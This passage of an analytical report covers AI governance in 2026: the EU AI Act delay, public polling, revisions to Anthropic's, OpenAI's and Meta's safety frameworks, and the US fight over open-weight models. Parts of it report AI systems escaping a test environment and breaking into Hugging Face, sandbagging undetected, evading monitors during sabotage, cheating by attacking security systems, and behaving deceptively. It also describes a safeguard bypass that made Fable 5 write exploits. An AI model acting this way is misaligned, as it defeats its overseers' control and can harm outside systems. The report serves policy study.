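After public anger about data centres and jobs grew, the networks pulled back. A week before the November election, Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. The money may return as lobbying when Congress takes up a bill. But the retreat suggests that an industry cannot always respond to higher stakes with more visible pressure, because voters can punish the candidates it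 supports.

### The delay of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act shows what can happen to an obligation as it comes due. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use in hiring or banks use to assess credit, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Similar rules for AI in regulated products were due a year later. The triggers were dates, not model capabilities.

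Two member states asked for more time well before the first of those dates. Poland proposed a pause at a ministers' meeting in June 2025, and the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. In July, 46 executives asked for a two-year pause. Their companies included Airbus, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, according to The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025). A trade group that represents Alphabet, Meta and Apple also lobbied for a more relaxed approach. The European Commission's spokesman replied that "there is no pause".

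The Commission later proposed such a condition anyway. The high-risk rules would have applied six or 12 months after it confirmed that technical standards and other compliance tools were available. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament both rejected this condition and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Parliament approved the final law in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), delays the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) dates the change to 27 July 2026, six days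 before companies would have had to comply.

Late technical standards were a cause alongside lobbying. The Commission had asked for the standards in May 2023, but the two standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one harmonised standard had appeared by October 2026, according to the timeline from the European Parliament's research service, *AI Act* (2025). Companies reasonably complained that nobody had told them in detail how to comply. A threshold compromise could fail in the same way if the tests are unfinished when a model reaches the threshold.

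The timing of the requests only partly supports the idea that pressure peaks near a due date. The executives wrote 13 months before the high-risk rules were due, but only a month before the rules for general-purpose models, the category that includes large language models. The general-purpose rules are the closest in the Act to a rule for frontier AI, and the late campaign did not stop them from applying on time in August 2025, although the power to fine model developers came later. The longer campaign did postpone the high-risk rules. Without a month-by-month record of lobbying, nobody can tell when the pressure was greatest.

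The case shows that a clear trigger does not guarantee that a restriction will take effect as agreed. The trigger was a fixed date, 2 August 2026, yet legislators changed what would happen on that day. With a capability threshold, people can also dispute whether it has been crossed. The crossing may come with much less warning too, which would leave companies less time to organise against the restriction and governments less time to prepare for it.

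The delay may also have settled little. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much and so might have welcomed a delay, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that the EU had only gained time. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, had warned in 2025 that a long postponement could deprive the law of the momentum it needs. If both are right, the same dispute will return before December 2027, with less support for the rules.

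The law that postponed the high-risk rules also added new bans. From 2 December 2026, it prohibits AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The victims of sexual images are easy to identify and their injury is easy to understand, which may help explain why they got protection sooner than people whom a hiring system might treat unfairly.

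### Public demand for rules

Crossing a threshold could likewise strengthen advocates of restriction, by revealing a danger that few people had taken seriously. Public opinion in 2026 gives this argument some support. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in October 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, compared with 60% in December 2025. Only 12% wanted less, and majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted more.

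The larger change was in how much people cared. In December 2025, 7% of Americans put AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. This matters for Olson's argument because a majority that barely cares about an issue can easily lose to a few companies that care a great deal. AI still ranked far below the cost of living, which 61% chose.

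Other polls had similar results. In a late September poll of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Hendrix compared five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The questions differed, so the range does not show a trend. A Harris poll in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

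Hendrix presents these results alongside a series of incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. Those incidents could explain the rise from August to October, but the rise also coincided with an election campaign and anger about data centres. When Navigator Research asked people for their two greatest concerns, 44% chose safety and security, and 35% chose the economy, including lost jobs. Some of the demand for regulation may therefore come from people who have never thought about dangerous capabilities.

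An incident can also create organised victims. The House chairmen cite public reports that an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026 with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Such an attack turns a risk spread thinly over everyone with a bank account into known losses for a few large banks, which can afford lobbyists. In the invented example, this would be like shifting much of the public's $200 million loss to five companies. Concern about China has also led the chairmen to support limits that others want because of misuse, which makes them new allies of a kind.

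This effect comes late for open weights, because an attack with a published model can help to restrict only later models. The incidents that Hendrix lists also involved agents that companies were running themselves, so they are not a reason to leave powerful models solely in those companies' hands. Asked to pick the three groups they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% of Americans chose independent experts and 21% chose AI companies. Someone who wants more regulation but distrusts the companies could support outside testing, which AI Frontiers also accepts, and still oppose a ban on open models.

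The evidence suggests that both sides grow stronger as the danger gets closer. Advocates of restriction gain public attention, while advocates of openness gain the support of businesses that depend on open models. The evidence does not show that restriction becomes less likely overall. But general support for regulation does not settle where a threshold lies or whether a particular model has crossed it, and companies have the advantage on such details. The EU, for example, kept its high-risk rules but postponed the dates on which they apply. A dispute over one model's release would also depend on details like these. If it lasted a few months and no rule yet forbade publication, the developer could publish the weights in the meantime.

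## What AI companies did as their own thresholds came near

Several AI companies have adopted if-then commitments since 2023, and their safety policies are the longest-running test of the idea. The test is imperfect because each policy binds only one company, which can change it without asking anyone. A threshold compromise would bind two political camps, and either would need the other's consent or a new law to change it. Still, the policies show how companies acted when limits they had set themselves were about to constrain them.

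### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised not to train or release models above a capability threshold without adequate safeguards, so it would have to pause if those safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic could get out of its commitments in two ways. The first was an escape clause, which releases a party from its commitment in stated circumstances. According to Karnofsky, the policy always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. METR had recommended such a clause in 2023 for companies that had tried everything else, including campaigning for regulation. A company that used it would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. The second was to amend the policy with the approval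 of Anthropic's board.

Anthropic first made several smaller amendments, listed in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024 it decided that its threshold for models able to copy themselves and survive without human help would trigger more tests instead of stricter safeguards. It also gave up a fixed safety margin because nobody could calculate one with confidence. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Other changes broadened the policy, such as new thresholds for models that speed up AI research or help state weapons programmes.

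On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic amended its policy so that those safeguards did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. It argued that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get it by bypassing the public version's safeguards than from a copy stolen by one of the few employees capable of the theft. That is plausible, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement just as it was about to apply.

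The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic removed its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. It cited a collective action problem, arguing that if one company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

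Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that a model would reach the thresholds that required a pause within two years. The company would then have had to protect its weights from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky thought the only plausible ways to do so in time were to pause, perhaps for years, or to tighten security so much that progress would slow just as badly. Anthropic was even closer to a lower threshold, its first for automating AI research. Two weeks before the revision, it had reported that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that threshold, but that it was becoming harder to rule out a crossing with confidence.

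The new policy separates what Anthropic will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help experts make new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers' safeguards withstand even well-funded attackers, which would probably require the fourth of RAND's five levels of security. Anthropic itself promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of misuse, along with advice to policymakers. It also commits to publishing a risk report on its models every three to six months and a list of safety goals against which it will grade itself.

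Anthropic retained a narrower commitment to delay models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its safeguards are as good as theirs. The commitment does not cover the most difficult case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

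### Whether a promise counts if its author can rewrite it

Some critics object that a company can rewrite its own promises. They expect it to do the wrong thing when it matters, and they want rigid rules because flexible ones leave room for self-serving reasoning. Karnofsky called this worry fair up to a point, but replied that AI changes quickly, so a rigid promise can bind a company to an action that no longer makes anyone safer.

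Karnofsky's main example is a pause by one company. He did not think it would persuade the others to stop, because some companies close behind would see it as an opportunity. Rigid rules can also do harm inside a company. People who have to carry out a requirement they think is unreasonable may satisfy its wording but neglect its purpose. Karnofsky worried that focusing on a few prominent security measures had led Anthropic to neglect more ordinary ones that protect against many kinds of attack.

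However, Karnofsky credits the old policy with Anthropic's strong filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Engineers had to build the filters into the company's products, staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partner companies had to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, but a public goal backed by the leadership gave them a reason to cooperate.

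A promise that a company can rewrite still has some effect, because a company that breaks or weakens it loses some trust and has to explain itself. The company will probably keep the promise as long as doing so is less of a burden than those consequences. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it could manage, but removed the requirement to pause because it judged that it could not manage a pause of several years. The critics go too far if they mean that rewritable promises have no effect, but they are right about the burdensome ones, which matter most to advocates of restriction.

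Karnofsky argues convincingly against promising to pause regardless of what competitors do, but he does not show that Anthropic had to keep so much discretion. An outside body could decide whether competitors had adequate safeguards and whether Anthropic should therefore pause. Under the new policy Anthropic decides this itself, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know the answer.

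Anthropic could also have waited and used its escape clause when a model reached the threshold. Karnofsky opposed this because he expected the announcement to alarm nobody and other companies to conclude that they could scrap a commitment once it became inconvenient. He also thought that a last-moment change would look worse than a considered revision. The dispute over the pause therefore reopened before a model reached the threshold, as soon as the people bound by the promise could see what they would have to give up to keep it.

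### OpenAI's rules for Critical models

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. It could continue to develop a model only if the rating with safeguards was high or lower, and could release it only if that rating was medium or lower. OpenAI could therefore develop or release a model with critical abilities if it showed that safeguards lowered the risk enough.

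In April 2025 OpenAI replaced these rules with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it presented as "adding more detail" on how to design safeguards and check that they work. The table compares the rules for computer security.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A model is Critical if, without human help, it can | find and exploit unknown flaws across all software projects, or carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal | find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal |
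| OpenAI may develop it further if | safeguards lower its risk rating to high or below | OpenAI has specified safeguards for the Critical level, and they "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| OpenAI may release it if | safeguards lower its risk rating to medium or below | safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

The revision made the threshold easier to reach, because a model no longer had to find flaws in all software, but it made the consequence more flexible. The 2023 rules would have required OpenAI to rerun the tests with safeguards in place and show that the risk had fallen two levels, from critical to medium, before releasing the model. The 2025 rules have no such scale for the risk that remains after safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees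 them.

OpenAI also added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the release has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's.

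A company can rewrite such rules, but they may be legally binding until it does. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and therefore California's new AI safety law, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a violation could cost the company millions of dollars. The wording of OpenAI's framework is open to dispute. It requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour (actions that the developer did not intend) before the large-scale internal use of any model with High cyber abilities, but its description of the danger refers to a model that can also work for long periods without human direction.

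OpenAI's rules for Critical models were first tested in August 2026, when the company could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI had written in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it had not done so. It also had no published safeguards for the Critical level, and the framework required it to halt further development until it had specified some.

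On 7 August OpenAI listed stricter controls, such as isolated test environments, encryption of the weights and monitoring of everything Astra did with software tools. It paused the work that did not yet meet them and continued the rest. OpenAI followed its rule if that list counts as specifying the safeguards, but if the rule required a complete standard first, it should have stopped all of Astra's development. The framework does not define what counts as specifying a safeguard, and only OpenAI judged whether its list qualified.

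The best-known pause that summer was instead a response to an incident. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, models learn from rewards for completing tasks. Astra had not taken part in the break-in, but some of its training stopped too. The suspicion that Astra was Critical led to further restrictions and kept some work on hold for longer.

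OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, and said the stronger security had delayed its research. It restarted its large training run on 28 August and declared Astra Critical on 1 September. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after first announcing that the model might be Critical.

OpenAI justified the release by arguing that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It did not rely on the escape clause about competitors. In tests with prompts designed to bypass the models' training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. At first, the company limited the most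 advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to, Astra could perform badly on purpose without being caught, and it could sometimes evade the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

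These results show that Astra's safeguards were better than its predecessor's in several ways, but not whether they were good enough, because the framework gives no figure for an acceptable risk. People could disagree about whether 91.5% is too low for a Critical model or ample given the filters and monitoring behind it, and both sides could claim to be applying the rule. The parties to a threshold compromise would have the same argument if they agreed to permit release with "sufficient" safeguards.

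GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, also rated Critical. The 2025 framework required the same judgment about its safeguards during development and at release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, describes the company's approach as alignment training, isolated environments, safeguards that block dangerous actions, and monitoring. The company had been working on new rules for some time. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it, but the framework to codify this was still unfinished.

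OpenAI could not have defended publishing Astra's weights in the same way, because most of these safeguards work only on a hosted model. Its 2025 framework accounts for this by treating the release of weights as a reason for new tests, which should include fine-tuning.

### Meta's move away from open release

Meta's policy is the closest of the three to a threshold compromise, because Meta wanted to publish its models. Its Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop developing it. If a model would significantly help with such an attack but not be enough to make it possible, Meta would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk to a moderate level. Meta could publish the weights of models whose risk was moderate or lower.

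Meta began to move away from releasing models openly before it had announced that any model was too dangerous to publish. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. On a call with investors that week, he added practical and commercial reasons, saying that some models were becoming too large for most other people to use and that sharing them might mainly help competitors. In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without publishing the weights.

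Safety and commercial reasons probably both played a part, and Zuckerberg's statements do not show how much each mattered. But if Meta had changed its position because of its safety framework, it could have cited a test result or a threat that a particular model had made possible. Zuckerberg instead referred to future dangers in general. The commercial explanation also fits the change. In 2024 he had argued that Meta could publish its models because, unlike its closed competitors, it did not depend on selling access to them. That argument is weaker once Meta has a leading model worth charging for.

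To an advocate of restriction, it may look as if the threshold worked, since the strongest model stayed closed. But a company that keeps a model closed for commercial reasons can also publish it for such reasons, for instance to weaken a competitor that sells access. An openness advocate's complaint is that Meta's threshold was supposed to protect the release of models below it, but Zuckerberg could withhold those too.

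### The Future of Life Institute's assessment

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risks, published an assessment of nine companies. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts" and thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

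Seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mainly on public policies, research and disclosures, along with a survey that five of the nine companies completed. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The French developer Mistral, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI failed.

The institute is not neutral. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". The reviewers included Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who have both warned publicly about the dangers of advanced AI. Reviewers with other views might have given different grades, especially for something as hard to measure as a company's preparation for existential risk.

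The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new policies. It is clearly right about Anthropic, which removed an unconditional commitment and explained why. OpenAI's case is more complicated because the company replaced a required reduction in risk with a looser test of sufficiency, but kept a rule to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards. A company could also remain just as careful after weakening its policy, or break a strong one.

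Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, objected that the assessment penalised open developers. It argued that its customers could build in the safety controls they needed, and that it was itself a risk for a few companies to decide in private what was safe for everyone else. The wider dispute can reappear in the choice of what to measure, because a reviewer who looks for promises to withhold dangerous models will tend to give a low grade to a company that considers openness a safeguard.

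### Delays that no outside rule required

After the institute published its assessment, both OpenAI and Anthropic held back valuable work. These decisions are the best evidence that companies will not always press ahead once their promises become inconvenient, although the decisions all concerned closed models.

| Company | What it held back | Length of delay | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | 2 weeks | The Hugging Face break-in |
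| OpenAI | A large training run for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August 2026 | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November | Results of alignment tests |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least 6 weeks, to January 2027 | More time for security and alignment |

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example, because OpenAI gave up the release of a model it had already built. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in September 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI enforced a standard that it had set itself and could have changed. However, it did so because of the model's behaviour,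 not because the model had crossed a capability threshold.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. In August it had argued in a 186-page report, described in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. In April it had added a sentence to its policy to make clear that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

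Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and other companies have not stopped. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to fix a serious weakness in its security or to make its next model better behaved.

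In February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would pause or significantly slow development on its own because of a policy of this kind. Over the following months, such policies had only slightly more effect than he expected. OpenAI's framework led it to stop some work on Astra, but only for weeks, and a break-in had already prompted part of the slowdown. Anthropic delayed its training, but it had already removed the requirement to do so.

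Other pressures help to explain the restraint. Andrew Freedman, who heads the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause. Its head of safety systems and several other senior staff had recently left. The summer's break-ins had also made the danger harder to dismiss. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reason to avoid a scandal but also not to fall behind. Freedman expected the length and strength of the companies' efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it was to check a model's alignment, either of which could change within months.

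## The American dispute over open weights in 2026

While AI companies were deciding what to do about their own thresholds, the US government faced the wider dispute over open models. It had put off a decision in 2024, but in the summer of 2026 some officials wanted to act against Chinese open-weight models immediately. The episode is a loose test of the deferred-conflict argument in public policy, because the two camps had never signed a deal and the 2024 decision to wait was only advice to the president.

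### What the government decided in 2024

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to study open-weight models. One of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), collected 332 public comments and in July 2024 published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently.

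NTIA advised the government to collect evidence on each risk, compare it with thresholds and be ready to act, if necessary by forbidding developers to publish the weights of certain kinds of model. This let developers go on publishing and gave people who feared later models reason to expect the government to keep watch. NTIA also wanted officials to measure the "policymaking runway", the time an open model takes to match a closed model's new ability, because restrictions work best before any open model has that ability.

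NTIA left the thresholds for later. Its appendix contains a sample grid for one risk, that AI might help more people make a weapon. The grid combines four levels of education that a person might still need with AI's help and four levels of difficulty in getting the materials. Restricting models is an option in 11 of the 16 combinations and the only option in two. In the other nine, officials could restrict the materials instead, and in most of those they could also limit how customers fine-tune closed models. NTIA said the grid illustrated a way of making decisions and did not propose actual thresholds.

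Even with a finished grid, restrictions would not have been automatic. When the evidence reached a threshold, the government was to "consider intervening", and it was to restrict models only if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. The two camps already disagreed about that balance in 2024, so officials would have had to settle that dispute once a threshold was reached. NTIA also admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

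President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, as the law firm Linklaters notes, and by the summer of 2026 the government had published no threshold for open weights. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that called for a different kind of threshold. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of classified tests, when a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Developers may then choose to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order states that these provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence for publishing models.

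### Export controls on two closed models

Ten days later the government used a different power to restrict two closed models. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected cyber defenders. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before letting any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, use either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

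Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what had alarmed officials. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model that Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

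Anthropic had an obvious interest in those results, but if they are correct, attackers could get elsewhere anything the order kept from them. Officials restricted Fable 5 because they were able to, since one company ran it on servers it controlled. A similar order could not have removed a downloaded model from anyone's computer.

The government did not publish the order or its criteria. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department had often sent private letters of this kind to chip exporters, but that an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department had never before treated remote use of a model as an export. The department had told companies in three published opinions, the last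 from 2014, that remote use of software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company complained that developers and governments still had no agreed way to judge how serious such a bypass was, and therefore had no standard for when a government should act.

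The affair gave both camps a reason to want a written threshold. Advocates of restriction had seen officials act on a disputed report about a model that may have been no more dangerous in that respect than earlier models. The affair also showed advocates of openness how quickly the government could withdraw a model without publishing a reason. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Open letters about AI development* (2026) that after what happened to Fable 5, it was reasonable to worry about limits on open models too.

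### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, it has 2.8 trillion parameters, scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than comparable models. Four days after the release, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models.

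Some officials had been trying to restrict Chinese open models for a year. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence, and circulated draft rules against the models. Security officials considered warning companies not to use them. The White House considered an order under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Colleagues who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all these plans, but by July 2026 some of those colleagues had left.

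One unnamed person close to the administration told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies had suggested a ban on open models every three to five months. If this account is accurate, the 2024 advice kept models open, but campaigning to restrict them continued.

The officials' main public complaint in July was about distillation, a way of copying a model by training another on its answers. It takes much less computing power than training from scratch. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and placement on the Entity List. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) observed that basing its case on theft would let the government act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open weights.

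The evidence did not suggest that K3 was an urgent danger. On 23 July, the week of Bessent's threat, British and American government testers published the joint evaluation that found K3 well behind the leading models in cyber ability. If an agreed threshold had been set at the level of those models, K3 would have stayed below it, and openness advocates could have cited the result as a reason not to restrict it. Without a threshold, officials could cite K3's price, its origin or the alleged theft as grounds for a restriction, and no test result could have ruled one out.

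An expert interviewed by the Council on Foreign Relations said that nobody in Washington was then trying to ban open weights as such, only Chinese models that happened to be open. The two were hard to separate for American users because, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the best open models and the best Chinese models were largely the same.

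### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

Microsoft organised the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which 25 companies published on 24 July. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in his first post on X (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). Google and OpenAI held back at first but signed that weekend, and by 2 August the letter had 235 signatories. Microsoft's August version also lists Amazon and DoorDash. The House chairmen later criticised DoorDash and other businesses for using Chinese models.

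Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website. The table sets his views beside the letter's.

| Subject | The letter | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Small firms and universities can build on advanced models | Agrees |
| Competition | Open weights spread the gains from AI | Agrees, at least for some uses |
| Customers' control | Customers keep their data and can avoid depending on one supplier | Agrees |
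| Distillation | A legitimate technique; targeted rules should deal with unlawful copying | Agrees on targeted rules, and wants a crackdown on industrial-scale copying |
| Loss of control over weights | Developers cannot control released weights, and altered copies are hard to trace | Agrees, and adds that guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply |
| Developing safeguards | Many researchers can find weaknesses and improve safeguards | Doubts that openness necessarily makes this easier |
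| Attack and defence | Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' | Doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more |
| Government action | Fund shared evaluation tools and avoid premature restrictions | Require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed |

The two sides largely agree about harmless models, and neither wants to prohibit open weights as a category. Amodei also opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, because legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to misuse them. The two sides disagree about models that might be dangerous, and Amodei proposes to settle the disagreement by testing. Evaluators would examine cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, and determine whether open models add to those risks and whether developers can reduce them.

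The letter's signatories did not accept this procedure, despite the apparent agreement. They support evaluation but do not call for compulsory tests before publication. Their demand for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" is also ambiguous. If a harm is demonstrated only when somebody has suffered it, a test before release can never meet the standard, because it shows only what a model can do.

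Tests would also leave part of the factual dispute unresolved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can find 100 serious flaws in hospital software in a day. Publishing the model lets both attackers and defenders find them. If attackers need a month to exploit the flaws, defenders gain when hospitals can repair them in a week, but attackers gain when repairs take a year. The model's test score is the same in both cases because it doesn't measure how quickly hospitals install updates.

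The same is true of Amodei's own example, engineered viruses. He compares the work of defence to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and produce Covid-19 vaccines. Amodei is right that people should not assume in advance whether society could defend itself, but evaluators who test a model can measure only how much it helps someone make a virus. To assess society's defences, they would also have to look at factories, clinical trials and stockpiles.

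His reply also does not specify which models are "sufficiently capable", who would judge the tests, what score would stop a developer from publishing, or what else should happen after a bad result. Two people could endorse his proposal while one expects a failed test to lead to a warning and the other expects a prohibition. Even a result that persuaded everyone of the danger would not address the letter's other argument, that closed models leave critical technology in the hands of a few providers.

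Finally, Amodei writes that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, which threaten China too. Just Security's article on regulating Chinese models suggests making access to the American market depend on passing safety tests. That would give some Chinese developers a reason to cooperate, but the incentive is weak for developers whose American users download the weights for free, as Airbnb and DoorDash did. Attackers could also still download a model that had failed the tests.

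### Whether a neutral rule can treat open models equally

Some openness advocates thought the safety arguments were a cover for business interests. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies would lock in their lead, and they organised the opposition. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought the fight was mostly about money and market power.

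Amodei's denial and the newspaper's account can both be true. He openly supports limits on chip sales to China and a crackdown on distillation, which would both hold back Chinese rivals without banning open weights. OpenAI signed the letter and said that the progress of Chinese open models was a reason for a national framework, not an argument against openness. When OpenAI called in September for rules based on capability, critics again suspected that open models were the real target.

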